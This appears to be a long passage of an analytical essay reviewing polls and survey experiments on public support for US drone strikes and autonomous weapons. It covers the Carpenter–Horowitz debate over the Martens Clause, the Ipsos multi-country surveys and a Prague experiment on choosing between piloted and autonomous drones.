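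When AP-GfK asked the same respondents about the risk explicitly, only 47% called the strikes acceptable if innocent Americans might die. Just Security's *American Support for Drone Strikes Plummets When Innocent US Civilians Killed* divides that figure into the 36% of the public who favoured drone strikes and accepted the risk, and the 11% who had no view on drones but accepted it. Four in ten supporters therefore would not endorse the strikes on those terms. The headline overstates the fall, because "favour" and "acceptable" are different tests and people say "acceptable" more readily. Still, the contrast with the steady 60% suggests that Americans who had read or heard something about the hostages did not connect them with their opinion of the programme until a pollster raised the risk.

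### Opinion abroad

Outside the United States the strikes were unpopular from the first international survey. *U.S. Use of Drones, Under New Scrutiny, Has Been Widely Opposed Abroad* (Drake, 2013) reports that more than half of respondents disapproved in 17 of 20 countries in spring 2012. Apart from the United States, the exceptions were Britain, which split 44% to 47%, and India, where almost half had no opinion. Half or more disapproved in 31 of 39 countries a year later, according to Dawn's *Drone strikes unpopular across globe, says US survey*, and in 37 of 44 in 2014. The list of countries changed each time, so the proportions (85%, 79% and 84%) are a rough guide, and it is safer to compare the same country across years.

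| Share disapproving | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28% | 30% | 41% |
| Britain | 47% | 51% | 59% |
| Germany | 59% | 51% | 67% |
| France | 63% | 55% | 72% |
| Japan | 75% | 70% | 82% |
| Turkey | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Greece | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Pakistan | n/a | 68% | 66% |

Britain is the only country in the table outside the United States where disapproval started below half, and it rose every year. In Greece and Turkey, disapproval started so high that it had little room to rise. Germany, France and Japan grew more tolerant in 2013 and then much less tolerant in 2014, when American support also fell.

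A drop in so many countries at once is unlikely to have come from domestic debates about drones. In June 2013, between the two surveys, Edward Snowden began revealing how much the US National Security Agency was spying on foreigners and Americans. Pew Research Center's *Global Opposition to U.S. Surveillance and Drones* (2014) shows that the share of people who believed Washington respects its own citizens' freedoms fell that year by 23 points among Germans and six among Americans. The survey cannot prove that distrust of one secret programme spilled over to another, but such a spillover would explain both the timing and the American recovery by 2015 better than anything that happened with drones that year.

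Pakistan took most of the strikes, but its comparable figures start in 2013 because the center asked Pakistanis a different question in 2012, as Zenko noted in *World and Women Hates U.S. Drone Strikes*. In 2013, 5% approved, 68% disapproved and 27% gave no answer. In 2014 the figures were 3%, 66% and 30%. Disapproval looks lower than in Greece only because so many Pakistanis did not answer. Among those who did, about 96% disapproved in 2014.

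Nearly all the strikes in Pakistan fell on the tribal districts along the Afghan border, where few Pakistanis live, so most respondents knew of them only from the news. These figures therefore don't show the effect of living under drones. Dislike of the United States also predated the strikes. Just 10% of Pakistanis viewed it favourably in the summer of 2002, two years before the first strike in their country, and 14% did in 2014. Opinion was so low throughout that polls could not detect further decline.

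### Experiments on civilian deaths and the law

Poll questions described drone strikes much as the government did, as attacks on terrorists. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist then at Cornell University, suspected that this wording inflated support, and tested the idea in an experiment she described on Good Authority. Respondents each read one of nine versions of the question, which varied on whether the strikes hit the right people and spared civilians, and on whether domestic or international law authorised them. About 52% of the control group supported the strikes. Support was between 27% and 29% among those who read that strikes "often caused a number of civilian casualties", or that some targets merely behaved like terrorists. It was also lower among those who read doubts about legal authorisation, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

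Reading one sentence about civilian deaths halved public support for drone strikes. This is among the largest effects in the research on drones, and it came after more than a decade of strikes, which suggests the public had not grown numb to such deaths.

The law professor Charles Dunlap objected that Kreps had recruited respondents on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks whose users are younger and more liberal than the country, and that the word "often" slanted the survey. Kreps and her co-author Geoffrey Wallace replied in Just Security's *Public Opinion, International Law, and Drone Strikes* that they had found similar effects after reweighting the sample to match the country's party balance. They added that even the lowest of the main estimates put civilians at about 7% of those killed between 2002 and 2014. The reweighting answers the objection about party, but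 it cannot correct for other ways such volunteers differ from the public. The objection about wording is stronger, because respondents read a contested description as fact, which rarely happens in public debate, where the government usually disputes it.

In their second experiment, Kreps and Wallace told respondents who was criticising the strikes. In September 2013 a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 adults read a statement about drone strikes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the United Nations or Human Rights Watch, or no statement. Some statements concerned whether the strikes worked, others whether they violated other countries' sovereignty or failed to protect civilians. The Joint Chiefs always defended the strikes, and the other two always criticised them. Kreps and Wallace published the results in *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone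 strikes* (2016) and summarised them in OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes*. Criticism on legal grounds cut approval by six to eight points. Claims that the strikes did not work cut it by about half as much, and the Joint Chiefs' defence added almost nothing.

The military's argument did not sway respondents, even though they found the military more credible than Human Rights Watch. The most likely reason is that they had already heard this argument many times, in the news and in the wording of polls, while the critics' objections were newer to them. If so, this is evidence that years of one-sided exposure had made people unresponsive to the official argument but left them open to objections.

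Support for drone strikes falls by 25 points, or about half of supporters, when civilian deaths are presented as fact. It falls by six to eight points, or perhaps one supporter in eight, when an outside organisation alleges them. The gap is a fair measure of how much the drop depends on who reports the deaths.

### Drones against crewed aircraft

None of this shows whether people are reacting to drones or to air strikes in general. To find out, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed 2,148 Americans in November 2015. Each respondent read scenarios in which some risk was high or low, then chose a strike by drone, by crewed aircraft, by either, or no strike.

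Danger to the air crew had at least twice the effect of any other factor. When the enemy had strong air defences, 58% chose the drone, compared with 23% when it had none. High danger to civilians reversed the preference, with 25% choosing crewed aircraft and 16% the drone, and twice as many people refused any strike as when the danger was low. When experts or lawmakers disagreed about legality, more people chose no strike, and whether the aircraft had a pilot made almost no difference.

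Many critics fear that weapons that pose no risk to their users make the public readier to use force. Macdonald and Schneider think their results cast doubt on this, because respondents who thought a target unimportant rejected strikes by either drones or crewed aircraft. Drones raised approval by at most 10 to 15 points. But every scenario offered a drone, and when crews were in danger, respondents switched to it rather than turning against the strike. The design could not show what they would have chosen without a drone, which is the question the critics raise.

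In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke (2018) use a series of survey experiments to test the critics' prediction that the public will back almost any war in which their country loses no soldiers. They separate two advantages that armies used to have to trade against each other: selectivity, the ability to hit a chosen target and little else, and the safety of the pilot. An artillery crew is safer than a mortar crew but less precise, whereas a drone offers both advantages. They conclude that drones have had "important but nuanced effects" on Americans' support for force, which falls short of the critics' prediction.

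A study in the journal *Political Psychology*, described in Just Security's account of the AP-GfK poll, suggests that people may object more strongly when a drone strike kills civilians because they expect drones to be accurate. In Macdonald and Schneider's survey, 60% of respondents thought drones were more precise than crewed aircraft and more likely to launch strikes. Yet after thirteen years of headlines about drones, over half could not identify the Predator, the best-known armed drone of the period, and 21% believed the F-16 fighter had no pilot.

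### Who authorises a strike, and the Kabul strike of 2021

Later experiments looked at the government conducting the strikes. France also flew armed drones against militants in Africa, but it sought United Nations approval, which the United States typically did not. *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare* (Hanchett, 2022) describes a Cornell survey by Paul Lushenko, Shyam Raman and Kreps in which such approval raised support for strikes and their perceived legitimacy.

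Lushenko's *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) starts from a puzzle. The public seems to regard French drone strikes as more legitimate than American ones, though both countries used the same type of drone against the same kind of enemy on the same continent, and both killed civilians. French strikes also received 60% less media coverage, which could explain the difference, since people cannot object to deaths they never hear about. UN approval could also explain it, and the Cornell experiment shows that such approval can have this effect by itself. In Lushenko's *Drone Strike Analyzing Public Perceptions of Legitimacy* (2023), judgments of rightful conduct depend on why and how a country uses drones. People may consider a strike legitimate simply because it hit its target, until they learn of its other effects.

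The most notorious strike of the campaign was one of its last in Afghanistan. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and scores of Afghans at Kabul airport, a US drone crew spent hours following a white car that the military believed was carrying explosives, then destroyed it in a courtyard in the city. The missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine others, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it a "righteous strike". After journalists reconstructed Ahmadi's day, the Pentagon admitted on 17 September that the strike had killed only civilians.

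From that admission, Americans learned roughly what Kreps had told her respondents in a questionnaire, and officials no longer denied it. Its effect on opinion is hard to estimate because the last poll in the series above was by then six years old and predated two changes of president. The nearest precedent with available polling is the hostage deaths of 2015, after which support for the programme did not change.

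## The first polls and experiments on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2021

While pollsters were asking Americans about drone strikes, a few researchers began asking about weapons that would choose their own targets. Almost none of the respondents had seen such a weapon in use, even on the news. Their answers are the closest thing to a record of public opinion before exposure, so it matters how firmly they held those opinions.

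### The Martens Clause

The polls grew out of a legal argument. In 2012 the Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity* called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. It relied partly on the Martens Clause, which the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899 and which later treaties repeated. Under the clause, humanitarian principles and "the dictates of the public conscience" still protect people where existing law does not cover a case.

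No treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons, so campaigners could argue that the clause applied. If it did, a poll showing widespread revulsion would be evidence in a legal dispute as well as a lobbying tool. Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, think the clause gives the public a say on new weapons, but acknowledge that legal scholars disagree about its meaning. "Conscience" might mean the considered judgement of governments and jurists, which public polls don't measure.

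Governments opened talks on the weapons in Geneva in May 2014. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who spoke at a side event, wrote on Good Authority that opponents of a ban considered public opinion too fickle, divided and easily manipulated to serve as a legal test, and said it might reflect self-interest or hype. Carpenter replied that researchers could check this by asking people for their reasons, as she had done the year before.

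### Carpenter's survey

In 2013 Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov, which matched the sample to the population on traits such as age, income, party and military status. The first question explained that a person pilots a drone, but that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions alone, and asked how respondents felt about the trend towards using such weapons in war. She reported on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that 55% were opposed, nearly 40% of the whole sample strongly so, while 26% were in favour and 18% were not sure. The second question asked about the new campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in all decisions to kill, which 53% supported.

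Carpenter tested whether the campaign's vocabulary had produced these results. She randomly gave some respondents the phrases "lethal robots" and "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", and others "robotic weapons" and a plain description of the campaign. According to Millar and Moon, the wording had no effect. With about 500 people in each group, she could have missed a gap of less than six points, but not a large one.

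Carpenter also asked respondents to explain their answers in their own words. Many who answered "not sure" leaned against the weapons. One had no concrete opinion but thought it "dangerous enough with a human controller, let alone a robot". She concluded that most undecided people favoured caution, which would make real opposition higher than 55%. Her conclusion is plausible, but she supported it with selected quotations and gave no count.

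Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. Hardly any argued that the weapons might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers, although some professional advocates of the weapons do. Some opponents worried about hackers, malfunctions or a future tyrant turning the weapons on Americans, and very few mentioned a robot uprising. Far more gave moral reasons. Three of the four most common labels that Carpenter attached to opponents' comments were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". The last label is ambiguous, because someone who fears that robots will shoot civilians may drop the objection if robots turn out to shoot fewer than soldiers do. Researchers did not begin to test that directly until later experiments.

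AJung Moon and two colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a study published in 2012. People who approved of armed Predator drones for practical reasons, such as the safety of soldiers, rejected a Predator that selected its own targets because they believed humans should always make life-and-death decisions. The comparison was lopsided, though, because the introduction to the first question mentioned that the drones spared pilots from danger, while the introduction to the second mentioned no such benefit.

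In Carpenter's survey, opposition to autonomous weapons was highest among the highly educated, people who followed the news, and the military, with active-duty troops the most opposed. This is weak evidence that familiarity with war lowers tolerance for these weapons. A sample of 1,000 that mirrored the country would include about six people on active duty, too few to support any conclusion about them. The link with news is firmer, but it shows only that well-informed people differed from others in 2013, and education alone could explain the difference.

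### Horowitz's scenarios

Michael Horowitz, then at the University of Pennsylvania, thought Carpenter had asked about the weapons without context. Someone who dislikes all weapons would oppose an autonomous one without objecting to its autonomy, and someone with no information might picture *The Terminator*. In 2015 he ran two related surveys of Americans and published the results in *Research & Politics* the next year.

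One group answered a baseline question close to Carpenter's. The question gave a similar definition and asked whether respondents approved of the United States developing such weapons. Other groups read the same definition with one of four scenarios added. The scenarios varied in whether the weapons would protect American personnel on ships and bases or carry out attacks, and in whether they would be more effective than the alternatives or no more effective.

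In the baseline group 48% were opposed, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure. Support rose substantially when the weapons would protect troops and outperform other options. A later review gives the increase as 41% to 61%, but its starting figure doesn't match the 38%, so the size of the increase is uncertain, though not its direction. Carpenter, in her critique on Duck of Minerva, agreed that favourable scenarios made people somewhat less averse. She added that 50% remained strongly opposed even then, which is hard to believe, since only 48% had been opposed to any degree without a scenario.

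Horowitz used a convenience sample, not a nationally representative one, so the 38% and 48% are poor estimates of national opinion. The sample matters less for the gap between groups, because he assigned people to them at random. In his baseline, as in Carpenter's poll, opponents outnumbered supporters, though opposition was seven points lower than in hers. His sample may explain that difference, but so may his question. He asked about developing the weapons and she asked about using them in war, and a person can support developing a weapon but oppose using it.

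### Neutral question or realistic scenario

Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience, because opposition depended on context. Carpenter objected in 2016 that his scenarios were leading questions. Horowitz told respondents to assume that the weapons worked and saved American lives, but never told them that the weapons might malfunction, kill civilians or make wars more likely. Carpenter wrote that he would have been the first to object if she had primed respondents with robots slaughtering civilians. She compared his scenarios to the ticking-bomb case that defenders of torture invoke, and pointed to research showing that most Americans opposed torture even when pollsters described such a case.

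Her other example, a well-known experiment in which Americans became more willing to use nuclear weapons under favourable conditions, was weaker. She said the experiment had failed to measure the effect of civilian deaths, but a reader pointed out below her post that it had measured this. In one version the nuclear strike killed 25,000 civilians and the conventional strike 100, yet 39% preferred the nuclear option and 52% would approve it. People can endorse a moral taboo in general and quickly abandon it when a scenario makes the forbidden weapon useful, which was closer to Horowitz's point than to hers.

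Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He wanted to know how people would react to the arguments politicians were likely to make. He also denied that the design was biased, noting that some respondents read that the weapons were no more effective than the alternatives. He had left out a scenario in which they were less effective because Carpenter had already shown that most people were opposed, and he strongly suspected that such a scenario would increase opposition. If even the best case for the weapons had changed nobody's mind, that would have been powerful evidence of a deep objection, but it did change minds.

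In the comments under Horowitz's post, Carpenter said she objected to what he inferred from this survey experiment, not to survey experiments in general. She saw conscience as what people think is right rather than what is expedient, and argued that people given a scenario about military advantage are being asked to set their consciences aside. Horowitz had already replied that the Martens Clause contains no such restriction and that weighing costs and benefits can also be a moral judgement.

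Millar and Moon sided mostly with Carpenter. They asked readers to imagine a poll on whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Respondents could answer based on how much they cared about terrorism, without knowing what a phased cyclotron was. A scenario about protecting troops has the same weakness, because people may approve of the protection rather than the machine. But they defended one feature of Horowitz's design, telling people that a weapon outperforms every alternative, because this describes something distinctive about the weapon and can legitimately inform an opinion of it. The problem with emotive targets has persisted. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns that many American experiments involve strikes on terrorists, which may inflate approval.

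Carpenter's neutral wording is the better measure for the legal question. The clause refers to conscience, and people who accept a weapon after reading that it saves their own side's soldiers may not have decided that it is right. Horowitz's warning still holds, however, because both surveys sampled only Americans, and a rule of international law needs support from well beyond one country.

The scenarios are more useful for predicting what a public will tolerate, but they cover only one side of the argument. In any legislative debate on these weapons, supporters will claim that they save soldiers and opponents will cite civilian deaths. Horowitz tested the first argument. The second cut support in half in Kreps's experiment on drones, so an experiment on autonomous weapons that tested both might have produced a range of answers far wider than the gap between Carpenter's 55% and Horowitz's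 48%.

### When an adversary builds them

Brookings, a Washington think tank, questioned 2,000 American internet users in August 2018. Asked whether "AI technologies" should be developed for warfare, 30% said yes, 39% said no and 32% were unsure. The same people then answered again, this time assuming that adversaries were already developing them, and 45% said yes, 25% said no and 30% were unsure.

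Everyone answered both questions in the same order, so this was not an experiment, and mentioning adversaries in the follow-up hinted at the expected answer. Still, opposition fell by 14 points while the undecided share barely moved, so at least a third of opponents dropped their objection when told of a rival. Their objection is therefore unlikely to have been a fixed moral rule. The question also covered much more than autonomous weapons, since AI for warfare could mean software that schedules repairs, which some people may have had few qualms about. The effect has lasted. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which support rose to 53% once another country was thought to be working on such weapons.

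### Volunteers and campaigners

Several international polls from these years reported large majorities against autonomous weapons. The Open Roboethics initiative, a research group at the University of British Columbia, published one in 2015. Of more than a thousand participants from 54 countries, 67% wanted a worldwide ban, according to *Most people want fully autonomous weapons banned (2015)*.

That is fewer than 20 people per country on average. The group said on Robohub that it had not collected representative samples everywhere, and it invited readers to take the survey and pass on the link. People who seek out a questionnaire on robot ethics are unlikely to have the same views as the general public. The 67% also seems to come from a question that asked respondents to suppose that certain types of autonomous weapon were to be banned, and then to choose air, sea, land, all or none. That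 wording makes "all" easier to choose than if respondents first had to decide whether they wanted any ban.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned polls with better samples. In October 2019 YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their government should "work towards an international ban" (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Only 13% said no and 14% didn't know or preferred not to answer, according to Swissinfo's *Poll*, and in the Netherlands 80% said yes. Ten months earlier Ipsos had asked the Dutch how they felt about the use of such weapons in war, and 68% were opposed. Even people who aren't sure about the weapons can agree to work towards a treaty, since that commits nobody to anything.

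### The same 23 countries, three times

Ipsos ran the only repeated poll of the period, asking online panels about the use of autonomous weapons in war in January 2017, at the end of 2018 and at the end of 2020. The campaign commissioned the last two rounds. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported 56% opposed in 2017 and 61% in 2018. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported 62% for 2020, though Ipsos put the figure at 61%. The totals are not quite comparable because each round covered a different set of countries (23, then 26, then 28).

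Twenty-three countries took part in every round. Their simple average was 56% in 2017, 61.0% in 2018 and 61.5% in 2020. The table shows the countries with the largest changes between 2017 and 2018. The 2018 and 2020 figures come from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) and Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*. The 2017 figures are the 2018 figures minus the changes that Human Rights Watch listed.

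| Share opposed | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36% | 60% | 53% |
| Turkey | 57% | 78% | 73% |
| France | 46% | 59% | 47% |
| Poland | 49% | 62% | 65% |
| Hungary | 61% | 74% | 70% |
| South Korea | 62% | 74% | 65% |
| Sweden | 62% | 71% | 76% |
| United States | 45% | 52% | 55% |
| Germany | 65% | 72% | 68% |
| Russia | 69% | 59% | 58% |
| Brazil | 52% | 46% | 62% |
| **Average of all 23** | **56%** | **61%** | **61%** |

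There are good reasons to doubt that the five-point rise between 2017 and 2018 shows growing opposition. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, said at the time that public sentiment was hardening against the weapons. But Human Rights Watch noted that Ipsos had slightly revised the question between those rounds, although Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) later described the wording as the same throughout. The first six countries in the table also account for most of the rise, and opposition had fallen back in all of them except Poland by 2020. Such reversals are common when a big jump is partly due to chance.

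Chance matters more here than in the polls on drones. Ipsos puts the uncertainty of each country's 2018 figure, after allowing for weighting, at 5 points for samples of about 1,000 and 6.5 points for samples of about 500. A change between two rounds therefore has to exceed about 7 points in the larger samples and 9 in the smaller ones to be distinguished from chance. The American increase from 52% to 55% and the German decrease from 72% to 68% are well below these thresholds. Brazil's increase of 16 points and France's decrease of 12 are above them, but they went in opposite directions.

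Between 2018 and 2020, when Ipsos kept the question the same, opposition rose in 12 of the 23 countries, fell in nine and stayed level in two. The average rose by half a point, but this may be only because Ipsos raised the upper age limit from 64 to 74 in 2020 and older people are more opposed. Opposition to autonomous weapons was therefore flat over those two years, and the evidence that it rose before then is too weak to rely on.

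Few people saw anything in those two years that could have changed their opinion, because the weapons had hardly been used. Opponents' reasons were just as steady. In both rounds, 66% of them agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half were concerned that the weapons would be unaccountable. Respondents chose from a list that Ipsos supplied, so the results show that the moral objection appealed to many of them, but not whether it came to mind first, as it did for many of Carpenter's respondents.

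Opinion differed widely by age. In 2020 opposition ran from 54% among people under 35 to 69% among those aged 50 to 74. In the United States, Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* reported that 41% of people under 35 supported using the weapons in 2017, compared with 28% of those aged 50 to 64. Drone strikes showed the opposite pattern, with Americans under 30 the least favourable group. Young people seem to have been warier of a drone campaign they had grown up watching than of a technology they had only imagined, but different pollsters asked the two questions about different things. In the Brookings poll, by contrast, the oldest respondents were the most willing to build AI for war if adversaries did.

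### Opinions people may not have had before the question

Individuals' views may have changed even where the totals held steady. Horowitz pointed out that people asked about an unfamiliar subject often give what political scientists call non-attitudes, answers made up on the spot that would be different next week or after one more sentence of background. Questions about autonomous weapons were likely to produce such answers, since most people had heard little about the weapons and had no reason to think about them.

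Several results fit his suspicion. In the Brookings poll, support rose by 15 points between one question and the next. In France, opposition rose from 46% to 59% and then fell to 47%, and 30% of French respondents had no opinion in 2020. But Carpenter's change of vocabulary made no difference, though a phrase like "lethal robots" should have easily swayed people with no settled view. The most likely explanation is that most people had a real, general aversion to machines that kill, but had not decided how much weight to give it against soldiers' lives or a rival's arsenal.

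Averages can also stay steady when some respondents have no real opinion. If a third of respondents answer more or less at random, their answers will cancel out in each round and the total will barely move. Only a panel could show how many people gave the same answer twice, and Ipsos drew new samples each time.

This complicates any later comparison. If opposition to autonomous weapons fell by ten points after several years of war reporting, people might have grown used to the weapons, or they might have formed a real opinion for the first time after earlier giving whatever answer sounded decent. Opinion on drones moved the other way in Pew's polls, where most of the Americans who formed an opinion between 2013 and 2015 seem to have come to oppose the strikes.

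## Whether opposition to autonomous weapons is fixed or depends on results, 2020 to 2026

People who form an opinion only when a pollster asks can change it later, and the direction of the change should depend on what bothers them about the weapons. Some opponents expect a machine to kill the wrong people. This outcome-based opposition should weaken if autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers do and grow if they make more. Others believe that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Neither good nor bad results should change the views of these principled opponents much.

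People who oppose autonomous weapons on principle and people who oppose them because of their likely results give a pollster the same answer. In the last Ipsos round, 61% of respondents were opposed. If most of them were concerned with results, ten years of accurate autonomous weapons could produce a majority in favour, and ten years of publicised accidents could make opposition nearly unanimous. If most objected on principle, neither would change the total much. Since 2020, several teams of political scientists have tried to distinguish the two groups.

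### Four kinds of reasoning

Michael Horowitz, whose 2015 scenarios had made Americans more favourable to the weapons, returned to the subject with the political scientist Sarah Maxey. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) sorts people by whether their view is a moral conviction and whether it concerns the weapon's inherent characteristics or the outcomes of using it, which gives four kinds of reasoning. A 2020 draft under the same title set up the categories slightly differently, around effectiveness and morality, but its four names fit the published scheme roughly as follows. The sample objections are illustrations.

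| | Concerned with what the weapon is | Concerned with what the weapon does |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral conviction** | Moral instinct ("a machine must not take a life") | Moral outcome ("it will kill civilians") |
| **No moral conviction** | Technology sceptic ("I don't trust computers with missiles") | Operational outcome ("it won't win battles") |

People in the moral-outcome group can feel strongly that killing civilians is wrong and still change their minds about a weapon that kills fewer civilians, although campaigners and their critics often treat moral objections as fixed.

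Horowitz and Maxey tested the scheme in two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They found that moral conviction was common, but that opponents had a mixture of reasons and some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all on whether the weapons would protect civilians. A legislature can therefore infer little from a poll showing widespread moral concern about how long that concern will last.

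The February 2020 draft already used two waves of the survey, so respondents most likely answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine put armed drones in the news every day. Their answers are therefore evidence of opinion before exposure.

### Two drones and a village

An experiment from Charles University in Prague comes closer to measuring how many opponents would change their minds. In June 2022, for the paper *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans on the survey platform Prolific to imagine that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force had intelligence about a suspected training camp in a village. Its commander could send a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot would decide what to hit, or an autonomous drone, whose program would decide. Either drone would keep the troops safe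 but might mistake civilians for insurgents.

The researchers then randomly divided respondents into five groups of about 200, gave four of the groups additional information, and asked everyone which drone the commander should use.

| What respondents also read | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones are equally likely to misidentify civilians | about 13% |
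| The same, and officers will answer for unlawful deaths | about 16% |
| The remote-controlled drone is somewhat likelier to misidentify civilians | about 61% |
| The remote-controlled drone is much likelier to do so | about 66% |

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka report the 7% share and the odds ratios between groups, from which the other shares can be calculated. A group's odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the share who chose it divided by the share who did not. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's.

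Nothing: 0.07 / 0.93 ≈ 0.075

Equal risk: 0.075 × 2.01 ≈ 0.151, and 0.151 / 1.151 ≈ 13%

Somewhat unequal risk: 0.151 × 10.24 ≈ 1.55, and 1.55 / 2.55 ≈ 61%

Because the 7% is a rounded figure, the later shares could be off by a point or two.

The jump from 13% to 61% is the largest effect in this field. It is nearly twice the effect in Kreps's study, where a sentence about civilian deaths cut support for drone strikes by 25 points. A modest advantage in accuracy produced the jump, and a much bigger advantage added only about five points, which could be due to chance. With groups this small, the researchers could have missed a real increase of nine or ten points, but the pattern suggests that most people who care about accuracy switch as soon as the autonomous drone is more accurate.

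About a third of respondents chose the piloted drone even when it was much likelier to kill civilians by mistake. This is the closest these studies come to counting principled opponents, and it is probably an overcount, because it includes people who did not believe the figures or had not read them carefully. The Ipsos polls imply a similar share. In 2020, 61% of respondents opposed the weapons, and about 66% of those opponents, or 40% of everyone asked, said that machines that kill would cross a moral line. But they chose that objection from a list without having to weigh it against anything, whereas the experiment made people weigh it against the risk to civilians, and some may have given it up.

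### What people assume about mistakes

Most of those who chose the piloted drone without any information about risk said that a human would make fewer mistakes. To check how widespread this belief was, the researchers gave the same scenario to another 300 Americans, who on average estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Those who rated the autonomous drone as safer were more likely to choose it, but those who rated the two about equal still leaned towards the piloted one. Fear of error therefore explains much of the aversion but not all of it.

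Horowitz warned in 2016 that moral attitudes are often unconscious and hard to put into words. Someone with a vague horror of killing machines may therefore give a practical objection because it is easier to write down. If this were the usual explanation, correcting the practical objection would have changed few minds, but it changed nearly half.

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) seems to contradict the finding about risk. In its three experiments on a representative American sample, varying a system from full human control to full autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought it was. The results probably differ because the Prague researchers described both drones to the same person, which invites a ranking, while someone who reads about one system has nothing to compare it with. News of a strike usually describes one weapon too,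 so readers may think less about the difference between a piloted and an autonomous drone than the Prague participants did.

Another limitation is that the researchers made respondents who first answered "neither" pick one of the drones, as earlier experiments on nuclear weapons had done. Someone who considers both strikes wrong would sensibly pick the less dangerous drone. The 61% is therefore a preference for one weapon over another, and the share who would accept an autonomous strike on its merits is probably lower. The 7% is also only a relative preference. In Carpenter's poll, which offered no piloted alternative, 26% favoured autonomous weapons.

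More important for the question of exposure, no group in the Prague experiment read that the autonomous drone made more mistakes than the piloted one. Horowitz also left out this scenario in 2015. Opposition that depends on results should grow when the weapons fail, but both experiments tested only whether it shrinks when they succeed. Opposition also had little room to grow in the Prague experiment, since 93% already preferred the pilot when they knew nothing about the risks.

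### Responsibility and dignity

Philosophers also object to autonomous weapons because of what they call the responsibility gap. If a weapon picks its own target and kills a family, the commander did not choose that target and may not have been able to foresee it. Blaming the commander looks unfair, and blaming the machine is meaningless. Whether evidence could answer this objection depends on what worries people. A rule that makes a named officer liable might satisfy someone who fears that nobody will face trial, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks it unjust to punish an officer for a machine's decision.

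Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka told one group that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise the risk to civilians and would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. The share choosing the autonomous drone was about three points higher than in the equal-risk group (odds ratio 1.22, p = 0.48), a difference that could easily be chance. With groups of 200, the study could have missed a real effect of up to about seven points, but the researchers also found no effect when they repeated the comparison in a larger survey of 1,037 people.

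In that survey, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, and 55% said the same about moral responsibility. People who said so were no less likely than others to choose the autonomous drone. Only eight of the 216 people who had read nothing about risk mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. Americans seem to accept the philosophers' point when asked, but it has little to do with which weapon they want.

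Zwald and colleagues found that as a system became more autonomous, people trusted its military operator less, but also blamed the operator less when a strike accidentally killed civilians. If the same happens outside an experiment, an autonomous weapon's mistakes may cause less anger at the officers who sent it, and legislatures that rely on scandal to prompt inquiries may open fewer of them. Zwald and colleagues asked about blame for the operator, though, and voters might direct their anger at the government or the manufacturer instead.

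The objection from human dignity is the most clearly principled of the three. It holds that a machine treats the person it kills as a data point because it does not understand what a death means. This objection would still apply however accurate the machine became. The Prague researchers reasoned that the indignity, if there is any, comes with every autonomous weapon, so they could not vary it between groups and instead measured people's sensitivity to it. A month after the experiment, they asked 836 of the same respondents how far they agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They also described a prison that planned to use an autonomous machine for executions, and asked whether this would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously.

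People with higher scores on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. The link was statistically significant but weak enough to disappear when the researchers weighted the sample to match the population. It also disappeared among respondents who had read that the piloted drone made more mistakes, which suggests that people set aside concern for dignity when acting on it would harm more civilians. The questions also partly measure the preference itself, since agreeing that only humans should kill humans is nearly the same as preferring the piloted drone.

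In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, and no respondent used the word "dignity" when explaining a choice. Still, 41% considered it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing, and one respondent wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". People can object on principle without sharing the philosophers' reason. *Too brutal for war*, an experiment on other kinds of weapon, also found aversion that results do not explain. It randomly varied the type of weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the effectiveness of a strike. Civilian deaths mattered most to Americans, but they still preferred some types of weapon to others when everything else was equal, and they liked cyber attacks best.

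### The same test in four countries

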